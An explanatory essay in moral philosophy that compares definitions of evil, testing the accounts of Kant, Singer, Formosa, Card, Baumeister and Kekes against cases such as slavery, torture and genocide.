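# Defining Evil: The Main Proposals and What Each Leaves Out or Lets In

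## What "evil" means here and what a definition must do

In moral philosophy, "evil" names the worst things people do to one another, such as genocide, slavery and torture for pleasure. Philosophers who study evil in this sense ask what separates these acts from ordinary lies, thefts and broken promises. They agree about most of the examples but disagree, sometimes sharply, about what makes them evil, and they have proposed many competing definitions since the 1980s.

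The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes a broad sense of the word from a narrow one. In the broad sense, anything bad is an evil, including a toothache, a harmless lie, a hurricane and a massacre. Philosophers of religion use this sense when they discuss the problem of evil, the puzzle of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God would let bad things happen. In the narrow sense, only the massacre on that list is evil. People use the narrow sense to condemn morally, so it applies only to moral agents and what they do, and not to a hurricane, however many people it kills.

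The philosopher Paul Formosa, in *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity*, splits the broad sense of "evil" in two. "Evil-b" simply means bad, as when people call an earthquake an evil. "Evil-w" simply means wrong, which is probably all someone means by saying that gambling is evil. Formosa separates the two because people who miss the difference misunderstand one another. For example, someone who calls an earthquake evil may not disagree with someone who insists that only people can do evil.

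In *The Concept of Evil*, Singer (2004) first sets aside several everyday idioms that confuse the meaning of "evil." A "necessary evil," such as a root canal, is only something unpleasant that one accepts for the sake of something better. A voter who picks "the lesser of two evils" need not think that either candidate is evil. For Singer, "evil" used precisely is the worst term of condemnation there is, and nothing really evil can be necessary.

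### Conditions, and two ways to get them wrong

Most of the definitions are lists of conditions. A necessary condition is a feature that every case must have. A sufficient condition is a feature, or a set of features, that is enough by itself to make something a case. Having been married is necessary for being a widow, but it is not sufficient, because divorced women have been married too. A complete definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so a complete definition of "widow" covers every widow and nobody else.

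"A woman who was once married" is therefore too wide a definition of "widow", because it includes divorced women. "A woman whose husband died in old age" is too narrow, because it leaves out women whose husbands died young. Some definitions have both faults, such as "a woman who lives alone", which includes many students and leaves out a widow who lives with her daughter.

A recurring fault in definitions of evil is that they are too broad. Formosa (2008) collects some examples in *A Conception of Evil*. Guy Adams and Danny Balfour describe evil as human beings inflicting pain and suffering on other human beings, which would include a doctor who causes pain by setting a broken bone. Fred Katz describes it as behaviour that deprives innocent people of their humanity, and he counts everything from small assaults on a person's dignity to murder. Katz thinks this breadth is a merit. Formosa objects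 that a definition covering both white lies and murder fails to distinguish evil from wrong, which is the difference it was supposed to explain.

For a failure in both directions at once, consider what happens when someone builds a definition of evil out of a simple utilitarian theory, on which an act is wrong if it fails to produce as much happiness as possible. The obvious definition makes an act evil if it produces as much *unhappiness* as possible. That is far too narrow. A torturer could escape the charge by pointing out that one more turn of the screw was available. So Formosa tries a looser version, on which an evil act comes close to producing the most unhappiness that the agent could have produced, and tests it on a person with three options:

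| Option | Effect on total happiness | Verdict of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Eat some cake | +1 | Not evil |
| Take a popular website down for a while, mildly annoying a billion people | −1,000,000,000 | Evil |
| Horribly torture one innocent person | −1,000,000 | Not evil |

The definition counts the website prank as evil but not the torture. Few people will want to accept this result, though Formosa admits that a determined utilitarian could do so and say that the rest of us have mistaken feelings about torture.

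How much a bad verdict should count against a definition depends on the case. People hesitate over whether a woman who has remarried is still a widow, and it would be silly to reject a good definition because it settles that question one way or the other. Formosa makes a similar distinction between hard and weak intuitions about evil. A hard intuition is a judgement that almost everyone holds and would give up only with great reluctance, however attractive the opposing theory. A weak intuition is one that many people would drop for an otherwise good theory. Formosa complains that philosophers keep rejecting definitions of evil because of weak intuitions. This seems fair, but it leaves a practical problem because philosophers also disagree about which of their intuitions are hard.

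### The concept and the conceptions

Philosophers define evil so differently that one might wonder whether they are all defining the same thing. The usual answer borrows a distinction that the political philosopher John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Rawls observes that people who disagree about justice can still agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons when they assign basic rights and duties, and that their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree because this description leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. The shared description is the concept of justice, and each full set of principles that fills in the gaps is a conception of justice. Rawls grants that the distinction settles no important questions.

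Formosa applies the distinction between a concept and its conceptions to evil. The concept defines the problem, and each conception is an attempt to solve it. The statement of the concept has to be neutral enough for rival theorists to accept, but specific enough to rule out toothaches and gambling. Formosa suggests that an act is evil when, because of its extreme moral gravity, it is "above and beyond mere moral wrongness". The clause about gravity is needed because an injustice might also be more than a mere wrong, but an injustice can be small. The phrase "above and beyond" deliberately leaves open whether evil is a very high degree of ordinary wrongness or is different in kind, with some ingredient that ordinary wrongs lack.

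Even this statement is not quite neutral. It is about acts, whereas Singer applies "evil" primarily to persons and organisations and only secondarily to conduct. Formosa also takes evils to be a subset of wrongs. Most philosophers agree, though the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry notes that Todd Calder does not. Still, it is hard to see how a statement could assume much less and remain informative.

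A conception of evil has to say more than that evil acts are morally worse than mere wrongs. That claim matches every clear case, but it is useless because it only repeats the concept. Formosa also warns against the opposite fault, using the deliberately absurd definition that an evil act is one that the agent does out of intense racial hatred, on a Wednesday, when the moon is full. This definition leaves out nearly every atrocity in history and includes details that explain nothing. A good definition should help us see why evil acts deserve our harshest words. If it does that well enough, we may also be justified in using it to correct a few of our judgements about cases.

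### Kant's definition, which is too wide

Immanuel Kant is one of the few major philosophers before the twentieth century who wrote at length about human evil without treating it as a puzzle about God. *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793) focuses on the will, and in particular on the maxims, or general rules, on which people act. Kant thinks that respect for the moral law and self-love, the wish for one's own happiness, both move every human being. Good and evil people therefore differ in which of these incentives they make the condition of the other. A good person pursues happiness only as far as duty allows, and an evil person reverses this order, doing his duty only as far as it suits him.

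Kant distinguishes three degrees of corruption in the will. In frailty, a person adopts the right rule but lacks the strength to follow it. In impurity, a person does what duty requires but needs some motive besides duty to do it. The worst degree is perversity, which Kant also calls wickedness, in which a person puts self-love first and obeys the moral law only on condition that doing so serves self-love.

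The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry points out that this ranking, oddly, treats impurity as worse than frailty, even though the impure person does the right thing and the frail person does the wrong thing. The ranking depends on the state of the will, not on the harm done to other people.

A perverse person might never break a rule. Kant remarks that self-love alone can recommend truthfulness, because telling the truth spares people the anxiety of keeping their lies consistent. He also mentions the liar who becomes honest for the sake of his reputation. This man's habits have changed, but in his heart he still puts himself before the moral law, so he belongs in the worst grade of evil.

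A man who tortures for pleasure puts self-love before the moral law, and so does a man who is honest only to protect his good name. Kant therefore places both in the same grade of evil, the worst he thinks a human being can reach. He does describe something worse, a will that would do wrong simply because it was wrong, but holds that only a devil could have such a will. As a definition of evil in the narrow sense, Kant's account is clearly too wide.

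Kant uses the word more widely still. He thinks that the tendency to put self-love first belongs to the whole species, "even to the best", so evil in his sense cannot single out the people who run death camps. As evidence he cites travellers' reports of pointless massacres, secret falsity between close friends, and the habit of resenting one's benefactors. He calls the vices of civilised life "the most offensive of all".

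This criticism is only partly fair to Kant. He is evaluating wills, and he can still add that torture violates a duty while telling the truth does not. He also may not have been trying to define the narrow concept of evil. Singer grants that Kant's account of human nature may be true but objects that it misses the topic, because not every rule contrary to the moral law is an evil one. If Singer is right, Kant was answering a different question, and the mistake would lie with anyone who uses his answer to define the narrow concept. Goldberg (2017), in *Can Kant's Theory of Radical Evil Be Saved?*, defends Kant against the charge that his use of "evil" for such mundane failings is emotional hyperbole. Goldberg argues that the theory still offers some insight into the psychology of perpetrators, but does not call it a fully adequate theory of evil.

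### How the narrow sense became a subject

Later moral philosophers did not take up the narrow question either. Singer searched the standard works and found almost nothing on it. Henry Sidgwick's otherwise thorough *The Methods of Ethics* does not discuss it. Hastings Rashdall's *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907) uses "evil" in its title as a better-sounding opposite of "good" and has nothing on evil as such.

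The Second World War slowly changed this. In 1945 the political thinker Hannah Arendt predicted that evil would be the central question for European intellectuals after the war, as death had been after the First World War. The historian Tony Judt, writing in The New York Review of Books (2008), points out that she was wrong for a long time, because most Europeans preferred to forget. The publisher Einaudi rejected Primo Levi's memoir of Auschwitz in 1946, and the small press that eventually accepted it printed only 2,500 copies. Public attention to the murder of the Jews grew only after the 1960s. Arendt herself wrote about the camps as early as 1951, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, and later about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the official who organised the deportations. The philosophers who began looking for necessary and sufficient conditions for evil in the 1980s were largely responding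 to her.

Formosa's *The Problems with Evil* describes the concept as unpopular in much of the twentieth century's ethical and political thought. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the categories of good and evil came to dominate the American government's response, according to *Comprehending "Evil"* (2002), an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*. In January 2002 President George W. Bush called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil". That same year Claudia Card published *The Atrocity Paradigm*, which defines evil chiefly by the harm to victims, and the philosophy journal *The Monist* devoted its April issue to the subject.

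The attacks probably explain only part of the flurry of philosophical interest that Singer credits to them. Philosophers rarely write and publish a journal issue in seven months, and Singer's own starting point was a pair of books from the late 1990s.

The politics did make a definition more necessary. Judt thinks that people now use the word so freely that they are losing the ability to tell ordinary prejudice and opportunism from evil. But the word seems hard to replace. Chignell (2019), in the *Introduction* to the collection *Evil: A History*, notes that people who would feel awkward using it in ordinary conversation still use it when they hear of a genocide or of parents who imprison and rape their children, because "bad" and "harmful" seem to leave something out.

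### Four places to look

Formosa sorts definitions of evil into four groups, according to where they locate the feature that turns a wrong into an evil.

Perpetrator theories focus on the wrongdoer's motive, intention, or lack of some scruple that would have stopped anyone else. Victim harm theories, of which Card's is the best known, focus on what the victims suffer. Audience response theories focus on other people's horror or inability to understand how anyone could do such a thing. Combination theories require more than one of these elements. Singer's is a combination theory because it requires both an evil motive and immense suffering.

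Formosa defends a combination theory, so he has a stake in how theories are sorted, but his rivals could use his classification without conceding anything. It does not settle every dispute. Two people who both define evil by harm can still disagree about whether evil differs in kind from other wrongs, and theorists in any of the families can ask whether a perpetrator with a good excuse has done evil at all.

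Much of the disagreement between the families of theories arises because each necessary condition added to a definition can only remove acts from its coverage. Theories with a single condition therefore tend to include too much, while each further condition increases the risk of excluding something, such as slavery, that any definition of evil ought to include.

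## Slavery, torture and genocide as tests of a definition

Philosophers test a definition of evil by asking what it implies about particular acts, such as slavery or torturing a stranger for fun, and they count a wrong answer against it. This requires them to know the right answer before they have the definition. That is usually not circular, because people can recognize examples of something before they can define it. People could tell gold from brass long before chemists knew what gold was, and if a chemical theory had implied that most wedding rings were not gold, that would have counted against the theory.

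### Choosing the clear cases

Singer holds that without clear cases there could be no concept of evil, and so no theory of it. He seems to reason that if careful users of "evil" never agreed on a single instance, nothing would settle which definition was correct. They need to agree on only some cases. "Bald" is a good concept because some heads are plainly bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs make the difference.

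Singer chooses his examples by his own considered judgement, and includes only acts that he thinks no one could reasonably doubt are evil. He does not rely on ordinary usage because people often call something evil only to vent disgust or anger, and some Americans have called Presidents Washington, Roosevelt and Reagan evil. A survey of how often people apply the word would include these uses, so he calls such studies useless.

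A philosopher's choice of examples can settle the definition in advance. Singer names slavery and several genocides, but the cases he describes at length are mostly crimes by individuals who kidnapped, mutilated or murdered people out of hatred or for amusement. It is not surprising, then, that his definition requires an evil motive.

In *The Atrocity Paradigm*, Claudia Card takes genocide, slavery, war rape, torture and severe child abuse as her models of evil. She gives three reasons for starting with atrocities, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes: they are uncontroversially evil, they deserve more attention than philosophers have given them, and they show the core features of evil "writ large".

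The first reason does not hold for her whole list, which includes the bombing of Hiroshima. Many people have defended that bombing as the least bad way to end the war, and even if they are wrong, the case is controversial. The second is a good reason to study atrocities, but it is not evidence about what evil is. The third matters most for a definition, but some features that stand out in an atrocity, such as the number of victims or the amount of planning, may belong only to atrocities and not to evil in general. Someone who studied only whales would likewise conclude that mammals are big and live in the sea. A good set of test cases therefore needs small crimes as well as large ones.

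### When a counterexample is weak

Formosa recommends against throwing out a definition as soon as someone finds an example it gets wrong. He favours what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles, until the two agree. He complains that writers on evil have nearly always adjusted the principles to fit the judgements.

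For Formosa, how much adjusting is reasonable depends on whether an intuition is hard or weak. He discusses two examples from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze, who argues that evil does not require enormous suffering. De Wijze considers it wrong but not evil to kill a spouse and the spouse's lover in a jealous rage, but he considers it evil for a Nazi to force a religious Jew to spit or urinate on the Torah. Formosa is not sure that he shares either judgement without hearing more, and he denies that either is firm enough to overturn a theory.

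Formosa discusses a case from Geoffrey Scarre more fully. Someone knocks the crutches from under a disabled old man, who suffers only shock and a few bruises. Scarre thinks this could be evil because it is so nasty, even though the harm is small. Formosa has three replies. He can accept that it is evil and say that such an attack normally does grave harm, since old people who fall break bones and lose their independence. He can deny that it is evil, and he tries to weaken our confidence that it is by imagining the attacker as a bored teenager showing off to his friends and the old man getting up muttering about kids. Or he can admit that his theory gives an unwelcome answer here and argue that it is good enough in other ways to accept anyway.

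The second reply is a little unfair to Scarre, because one can imagine a nastier attacker than a thoughtless teenager. Many people would judge a grown man much more harshly if he had planned the attack and relished the victim's humiliation. But this also helps Formosa, since a verdict that changes so easily with the details is a poor reason to reject a theory.

The third reply depends on there being other ways for a theory to be good. Formosa proposes five "theoretical virtues", each of which makes a theory of evil preferable if all else is equal:

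1. It fits well with at least one important theory of what makes acts wrong.
2. It rests on a plausible and detailed account of human psychology.
3. It explains why evil acts deserve our strongest condemnation.
4. It can convincingly change or extend some of our judgements about evil.
5. It has the right level of generality, so that it is neither as empty as "worse than wrong" nor cluttered with arbitrary details.

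These virtues cannot justify a definition that gets the cases wrong. The utilitarian definition that counted a website prank as evil and a torture as not evil fits a major theory of wrongdoing very well, but it is still hopeless. The fourth virtue, convincingly extending people's judgements about evil, is the most interesting. Formosa argues that if evil involves the lasting destruction of a person's ability to run her own life, then rape, wife-beating and the sexual abuse of children should be central examples, although people usually think first of death camps and serial killers. That seems right. But fanatics also have theories that extend people's judgements about evil, so a lot depends on whether the extension is convincing.

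Formosa tests his own theory against the five virtues and finds that it has them all. This shows how to use the list, but it isn't a reason to prefer his theory over the others until someone tests them the same way.

### Slavery

Formosa calls an intuition hard partly because very many people hold it. So the judgement that slavery is evil is a hard intuition today, but it would have been a weak one in a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery.

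In the American South before the Civil War, slavery was lawful and profitable, and respectable clergymen defended it. A planter could own a hundred people without wishing any of them ill. He wanted his cotton picked cheaply, and if he had them whipped, it was for that purpose. A definition of evil that requires malice, meaning a wish for others to suffer, leaves him out. So does one that requires the wrongdoer to recognise that he is doing wrong. A definition that requires contemporaries to have been horrified also leaves him out, unless it counts the enslaved, who presumably were.

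Defenders of a motive requirement can still reply that willingness to ruin people's lives for money is itself an evil motive. Singer comes close to this when he includes those who deliberately inflict suffering "without caring". That probably saves the definition, but it means that an evil motive can be much more ordinary than a wish to hurt.

Slavery also shows that grave harm is not the same as pain. Card thought that calling slavery an injustice was "almost an understatement", according to a profile for Card's university (Brooks 2010). In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson described slaves as socially dead. The society around them recognised no tie between a slave and her parents, children or ancestors. Where slavery was hereditary, people were born into this condition, which Patterson called natal alienation. An owner who fed a slave well and never struck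 her could still sell her son. A measure of harm that counts only bodily suffering would leave this out.

### Torture

Singer describes a 1978 crime in which Lawrence Singleton offered a lift to Mary Vincent, who was fifteen. He raped her repeatedly, cut off her hands with a hatchet and left her in a culvert to die. She survived and testified against him.

Singleton's crime had one victim, and she lived, yet nobody seriously doubts that it was evil. So a definition cannot require many victims or a death. The number of victims may still affect how evil something is. A planned massacre of thousands is presumably worse than the torture of one person, and a definition can accept this as long as it counts both as evil.

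Torture for pleasure or out of contempt is a clear case of evil. Torture to find a hidden bomb raises the further question of whether it is justified, and people's judgements about it are much less firm.

Torture can do lasting damage to survivors. Formosa draws on the psychiatrist Judith Herman's work on prolonged captivity, in which a captor controls the prisoner's food, sleep, light and company, and often makes her betray the people she loves. The aim is to destroy her sense that she governs her own life. But an unusually resilient victim might come through without lasting damage, and Formosa thinks, plausibly, that the torturer would still have done evil. If so, a definition based on harm should consider what such an act normally does to people as well as what it did to the particular victim.

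### Genocide

Raphael Lemkin, a lawyer who had fled Poland for the United States, coined the word "genocide" in 1944 from the Greek for race or tribe and the Latin for killing. His campaigning led to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948), which came into force in 1951.

Article II of the Convention gives the definition in two parts. The first concerns intention. The United Nations requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a group that is national, ethnic, racial or religious, and to destroy it "as such". The second part lists the acts that count when people do them with this intention:

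- killing members of the group
- causing them serious physical or mental harm
- imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- taking measures to prevent births within the group
- forcibly moving its children to another group.

Only the first of the five acts listed in Article II of the Genocide Convention, killing members of the group, requires anyone to die. A government that took all the children of a small people and raised them as members of another group, in order to make that people disappear, would commit genocide under Article II without killing anybody. We may be somewhat less sure that this is evil than that mass murder is, but few people would want a definition on which such a government did nothing evil.

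Genocide is also collective, so no one person commits all of it. Singer quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon on the Argentine state's campaign of terror, in which the torturers depended on many administrators who answered telephones, kept records and drove cars. Singer holds that a knowing accessory to evil is evil too. Many of these accessories hated nobody and never touched a victim. A definition that requires cruelty, or requires each wrongdoer to cause grave harm alone, excludes most of the people who make a genocide possible.

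Other participants act from ideology and believe that the killing is right. Singer treats the Holocaust as a paradigm of evil, but his scheme has difficulty with these people. He grades evil by what the agent knows or believes, and excludes anyone who judges the act good, unless that person would call the same treatment of his own people evil. So whether a convinced Nazi did evil seems to depend on whether he would have applied a different standard to his own people.

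### Social death

If genocide need not kill, its distinctive harm must be something other than death. In *Genocide and Social Death*, Card (2003) asks what the crime of genocide adds to the laws that already forbid murder, rape, torture and deportation. Her answer is social death, a term she takes from Patterson and uses to mean the loss of social vitality. Social vitality consists of the relationships, both with the living and between generations, that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. Card thinks its loss is central to the evil of every genocide, including those that kill millions.

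For Card, the harm falls on individuals, who suffer it because they belong to the group, and the group is not an extra victim. On this view the Nuremberg laws, which stripped German Jews of citizenship, were part of the genocide and not just preparation for it. Those who survived the camps could remember the customs of their villages, but many had no family or village left to practise them with.

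The philosopher Laurence Thomas denies that the Holocaust natally alienated Jews as American slavery did Africans, because the central traditions of Judaism survived. Card replies that a tradition can survive even when particular people lose their connection to it. Some children hidden by Christian families, for example, grew up without knowing they were Jewish. The reply seems right, since the survival of Jewish life in New York did little for someone who had lost everyone in Poland. But it makes social death a matter of degree, and refugees from ordinary wars also lose some of their social vitality.

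Card's idea of social death works less well for the villages in eastern Europe where mobile killing units shot everyone without warning. She says that the victims suffered a sudden social death before the physical one, and that the murders belonged to a larger plan to destroy Judaism. The larger plan explains why the shootings were genocide. Her claim about social death is harder to accept, because for someone with an hour to live, social death can add only a little to the loss of life itself.

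*Social death and the loss of a 'world'* (2017) draws on in-depth interviews with survivors of other genocides, in Darfur and the Nuba Mountains of Sudan, all of whom were by then living in the United States or Britain. It concludes that Card's concept captures the depth and character of what they suffered. Exiles may feel the loss of a community especially keenly, so the interviews are better evidence that social death is a real and grave harm than that it is the defining harm of genocide.

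Social death can also be applied too broadly. Davion (2009), in *Feminist Perspectives on Global Warming, Genocide, and Card's Theory of Evil*, considers Alaskan villagers who must move because of erosion and melting ice, and argues that failing to help them keep their cultural identity can be genocidal. Under Article II, the failure would be genocide only if somebody intended to destroy the group. Davion's conclusion is easier to reach on Card's account, because Card is willing to count measures that foreseeably destroy such a group, even if nobody aims to destroy it. The neglect may be shameful, but most people would not class it with the Rwandan genocide. Social death is better understood as an account of one grave harm than as a sufficient test for genocide or evil.

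### Could a genocide be less than the worst?

In *Bad versus Evil*, a paper for a genocide studies seminar at Yale, Morton argues that some possible genocides would not be among the most wrong acts that people can commit. He warns his audience that philosophers use imaginary cases. He defines genocide more narrowly than the Genocide Convention does, as mass murder in which all the victims share a race or ethnicity.

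He first imagines that someone kills everyone whose surname begins with Q. This is terrible, he says, because all those individual people are lost, and the killer's strange way of choosing them is secondary. He concludes that murdering many related people is no worse than murdering as many unrelated ones. A company that knowingly sold an infant formula that would kill millions would therefore do something worse than a Scottish clan that wiped out a small rival clan, though only the clan would be guilty of genocide.

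The comparison between the clan and the company is convincing, but it shows only that genocides differ in size. The clan has still done something evil, so a definition should set a threshold for evil and not reserve the word for the worst acts imaginable.

The Q example is weaker. People whose names begin with Q share no language, customs or ancestors as a group, so on Card's view they have no common life for the killer to destroy. The example shows that shared genes or labels add nothing to the wrong, but destroying a shared way of life still might. Morton himself says that most genocidal projects aim to murder a culture as well as people. He considers the Australian policy of taking Aboriginal children from their families, and imagines officials who adopted it purely to be rid of Aboriginal people. He thinks this would be extremely evil but less bad than some mass murders. It would probably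 be genocide under Article II. Card doubts that physical death is obviously worse than social death, so she might resist Morton's ranking, but it is hard to believe that killing all the children would have been no worse.

Morton's last case is meant to be a genocide that is not evil at all. Aliens will destroy all life on earth unless no Swedes are left in a hundred years. The Swedes agree to have no children, and at the end doctors gently kill the last few centenarians. Morton says this is genocide under his definition, though nobody acts from a bad motive.

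Whether it is genocide depends on how one uses the word. Card agrees with the philosopher Hugo Bedau that genocide resembles murder, and differs from homicide, in being wrongful by definition. A killing in self-defence is a homicide but not a murder, so the end of the Swedes might likewise be a tragedy but not a genocide. On this definition, genocide remains a clear case despite Morton's example of the aliens, but the judgement that genocide is always wrong is less informative than it seemed. Real genocides are better tests, because we can describe what people did in them without using the word. Morton grants that nearly all of them were evil on a large scale.

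### The test cases

Ten cases will test the definitions. Some come from disputes among philosophers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, and the negligent driver is one of Formosa's examples. Small changes in the details can change the verdict, as with the old man's crutches, so the facts of each case are fixed below.

| Case | The facts |
|---|---|
| Sadistic torturer | He tortures one stranger because he enjoys it, and she survives. |
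| Slaveholder for profit | He lawfully owns people, works them hard and sells their children. He bears them no ill will, and his neighbours respect him. |
| Desk killer | He schedules trains to a death camp, knowing what happens there. He hates nobody and wants a promotion. |
| Sincere ideologue | He helps to exterminate a people because he is convinced that it is his duty. |
| Failed bomber | He plants a bomb in a crowded room, but the police disarm it in time. |
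| Hidden voyeur | He secretly enjoys watching someone suffer terribly. He did not cause the suffering and cannot stop it, and the victim never knows. |
| Bully | He torments a weaker boy at school, who is miserable for a while but recovers. |
| Negligent driver | Upset at losing his job, he drives carelessly and kills a blameless pedestrian. |
| Pleased liar | He tells a harmless lie and enjoys getting away with it. |
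| Hurricane | It kills thousands of people, and nobody is to blame. |

Some cases test a definition better than others. A definition is too narrow if it leaves out the torturer or the slaveholder, and too wide if it lets in the pleased liar or the hurricane. The desk killer and the ideologue should count as evil too, although some philosophers would first want to know more about what they believed. Formosa says only that the negligent driver is "arguably" not evil, but most people would probably agree with him. Philosophers disagree about the failed bomber, the voyeur and the bully, so how a definition classifies any of them is a weak reason to accept or reject it.

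## Defining evil by the harm to the victim

The simplest definitions of evil depend only on what one person does to another. In a 1997 book on cruelty and violence, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister defines evil as "intentional interpersonal harm". This covers torture and slaveholding but not hurricanes. It also covers school bullying and deliberately stepping on a rival's foot. Baumeister accepts these minor cases because he wants to explain petty everyday cruelties as well as great crimes, and he avoids what he calls the grandiosity of the word "evil".

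Singer objects that this definition does not distinguish evil from cruelty or ordinary wrongdoing. He is right, though the objection does little to undermine Baumeister's psychology. A psychologist can study evil and ordinary wrongdoing together if the same process causes both, just as a geologist can study tremors that nobody feels together with earthquakes that flatten cities. But a definition of evil still has to distinguish the two.

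Singer is less convincing about causes. Baumeister traces evil to four roots: the desire for material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and sadistic pleasure. Singer thinks only sadistic pleasure, without further qualification, is a cause of evil as such. But the slaveholder acted for gain, and the ideologue who helped to exterminate a people acted from a kind of idealism. Any good definition has to cover both.

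In a 1998 encyclopedia article on evil, John Kekes offered a stricter definition, "serious unjustified harm inflicted on sentient beings". "Serious" excludes the rival's sore foot, and "unjustified" excludes the surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg. Singer agrees that every evil inflicts harm of this kind, but he denies that such harm is enough. His counterexample is a lie that does far more damage than the liar intended or foresaw. If someone gives a colleague the wrong address for a meeting as a joke, and a lorry kills the colleague on the way there, the harm is serious and unjustified, but it would be absurd to call the joke evil.

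Singer concludes that a lie of this sort is evil only if the liar intended the serious harm. The example doesn't support so strong a condition, because what seems to excuse the joker is that nobody could have predicted the lorry. A man might tell the secret police lies about his neighbour to get the neighbour's flat, knowing that they will send the neighbour to a labour camp. He may not care whether the neighbour suffers, and he would be just as happy if the neighbour moved abroad, but his lie still looks evil. Elsewhere in the same paper Singer gives a weaker condition, on which an act is not evil if the agent neither intended the harm nor could reasonably have foreseen it. That condition excuses the joker but still allows the informer's lie to count as evil.

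### Card's definition of 2002

Claudia Card builds the weaker condition into *The Atrocity Paradigm*. Her definition is of "an evil", and it applies first of all to a harm. A harm is an evil, according to the text that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, if it meets three conditions:

1. It is "reasonably foreseeable (or appreciable)".
2. Someone has "culpably inflicted (or tolerated, aggravated, or maintained)" it.
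3. It "deprives, or seriously risks depriving, others of the basics" that make a life possible and tolerable or decent, or that make a death decent.

The first condition concerns what people could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did, so someone who never thinks about the consequences can still be responsible for an evil. In a version of the definition that *A Conception of Evil* quotes, Card adds that the harm "need not be highly probable".

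The second condition covers much more than inflicting harm. Singer describes a case from Texas in which a man held two women captive in an apartment, one of them for nine months, and repeatedly beat and raped them. The neighbours could hear the screaming all day, but none of them called the police. Singer hesitates over the neighbours and decides that if they were not evil, they were at least wicked. Card's definition supports a firmer judgment, because the neighbours culpably tolerated the harm.

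The same condition excludes hurricanes, since nobody is to blame for them. The review points out a small difficulty. An all-powerful God could have prevented a hurricane, so Card's flat statement that natural disasters are not evils assumes that no such God exists. Card says that believers can adapt the theory, which seems enough for a definition meant to work without theology.

The third condition sets the level of harm. UW–Madison's *From bad to worse* (2001), a news article about the forthcoming book, gives examples of the basics: uncontaminated food, water and air, sleep, shelter, and relationships with other people. Severe physical or mental suffering also counts as an intolerable harm. For Card, a tolerable life must have at least some worth in itself, judged from the position of the person who lives it. A prisoner's life doesn't become tolerable just because he gets used to hunger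 and filth, and the usefulness of a slave's life to her owner doesn't count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Card's intolerable harm as harm that makes life not worth living from the victim's point of view. If we apply that summary to a whole life, it could exclude victims who go on to live well. Mary Vincent survived after Lawrence Singleton mutilated her and left her to die, and he did her an evil whatever she later made of her life. Card's own wording avoids the problem because it covers harm that takes away the basics or seriously risks doing so. The mention of risk probably brings in the failed bomber. The clause about death covers people whose lives are nearly over, such as a dying man whose nurses leave him thirsty and alone for his last two days.

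### Leaving out the motive

The three conditions do not include malice, cruelty or hatred. Card gave one reason for this in 2001, observing that wrongdoing "can be negligent, reckless, unscrupulous or callous from indifference". She inferred that harm must be what separates evil from ordinary wrongdoing. This inference has a gap. Wrongs have many motives, but perhaps only some of those motives can produce evil, in which case harm would be only part of the difference.

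Her other reason is practical. She wanted a theory that would direct attention to relieving victims' suffering, and for that purpose the victims' condition matters more than the guards' state of mind. She thought philosophers had spent too long on the psychology of perpetrators, and she partly blamed Friedrich Nietzsche. In her view, his *Genealogy of Morality* had led secular thinkers to ask why people want to call things evil and to neglect the evils themselves. She also argued that feminists and other activists should give evils priority over unjust inequalities.

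This is a good reason to care about harm, but it doesn't quite explain the definition. People starving because of a drought need food as badly as people starved by a government. If only the victims' needs mattered, Card could have dropped culpability along with motive. She kept culpability, so she must think something about the wrongdoer matters to whether a harm is an evil, and she needs to explain why motive doesn't.

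The cases are a better argument for Card's definition. The slaveholder wants money, the desk killer wants a promotion, and the ideologue wants to do his duty. On Card's definition all three are responsible for evils, and we don't need to find a common motive or settle what the desk killer's motives really were. Formosa rejects her theory but admires this feature of it. He thinks that evil has many roots, among them greed, boredom, honour and faith, and that a theory focused on victims handles this variety more elegantly than its rivals. Card's definition also correctly excludes the pleased liar, who has deprived nobody of anything basic, however much he enjoys his lie.

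The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry suggests that Card's definition implicitly brings motive back in. Her evildoers foresee a terrible harm and have no justification for it, so they must want something that isn't worth the harm. This holds for the slaveholder and the desk killer but not for everyone Card covers, because she requires only that the harm was foreseeable, not that the person foresaw it. A careless pharmacist who never checks the labels may not be putting any goal ahead of her customers' lives, since she hasn't thought about them.

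### From "culpable" to "inexcusable"

Card (2010) revised the definition in her second book on the subject, *Confronting Evils*, which defines evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". The harm requirement is unchanged, but "inexcusable" replaces "culpable".

The change helps with evils that many people commit together. Brooks (2010), in *Booksmart*, reports Card's explanation that the individuals who carry out an atrocity may not be fully at fault, while the rules of the institution they serve are inexcusable. The harm they do together far exceeds what any one of them contributes. A clerk who records the names of ships in a slave port, for example, plays a minor part and may have a good deal to be said in his favour. If a definition required culprits whose guilt matched the harm, we might never find enough of them, and slavery would look like a huge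 harm involving many slightly guilty people. Card can instead say that nothing excuses the practice, and consider each clerk's guilt separately.

She does this by distinguishing between being culpable and being blamable. According to a review of the second book, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people are culpable in Card's sense when they lack a good excuse, and how far we should blame them depends on their reasons, objectives, circumstances and faults. Trivial reasons and ordinary human weakness are not good excuses. Motives therefore matter in Card's later theory, but only to how much blame a person deserves.

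### Three ways of setting the level of harm

Any definition based on harm needs a threshold, and philosophers set it differently. Card sets it at the loss of the basics of a tolerable life. Kekes, in another work from 1998, calls a harm serious if it "interferes with the functioning of a person as a full-fledged agent".

Taken literally, Kekes's threshold is too low, because even a sleepless night or a broken wrist interferes with a person's functioning. It may also exclude some of the worst cases. Newborn babies and dogs are not full-fledged agents, so it is unclear how torturing them could interfere with their functioning as agents. Yet Kekes's own definition of evil covers harm to sentient beings, which include both.

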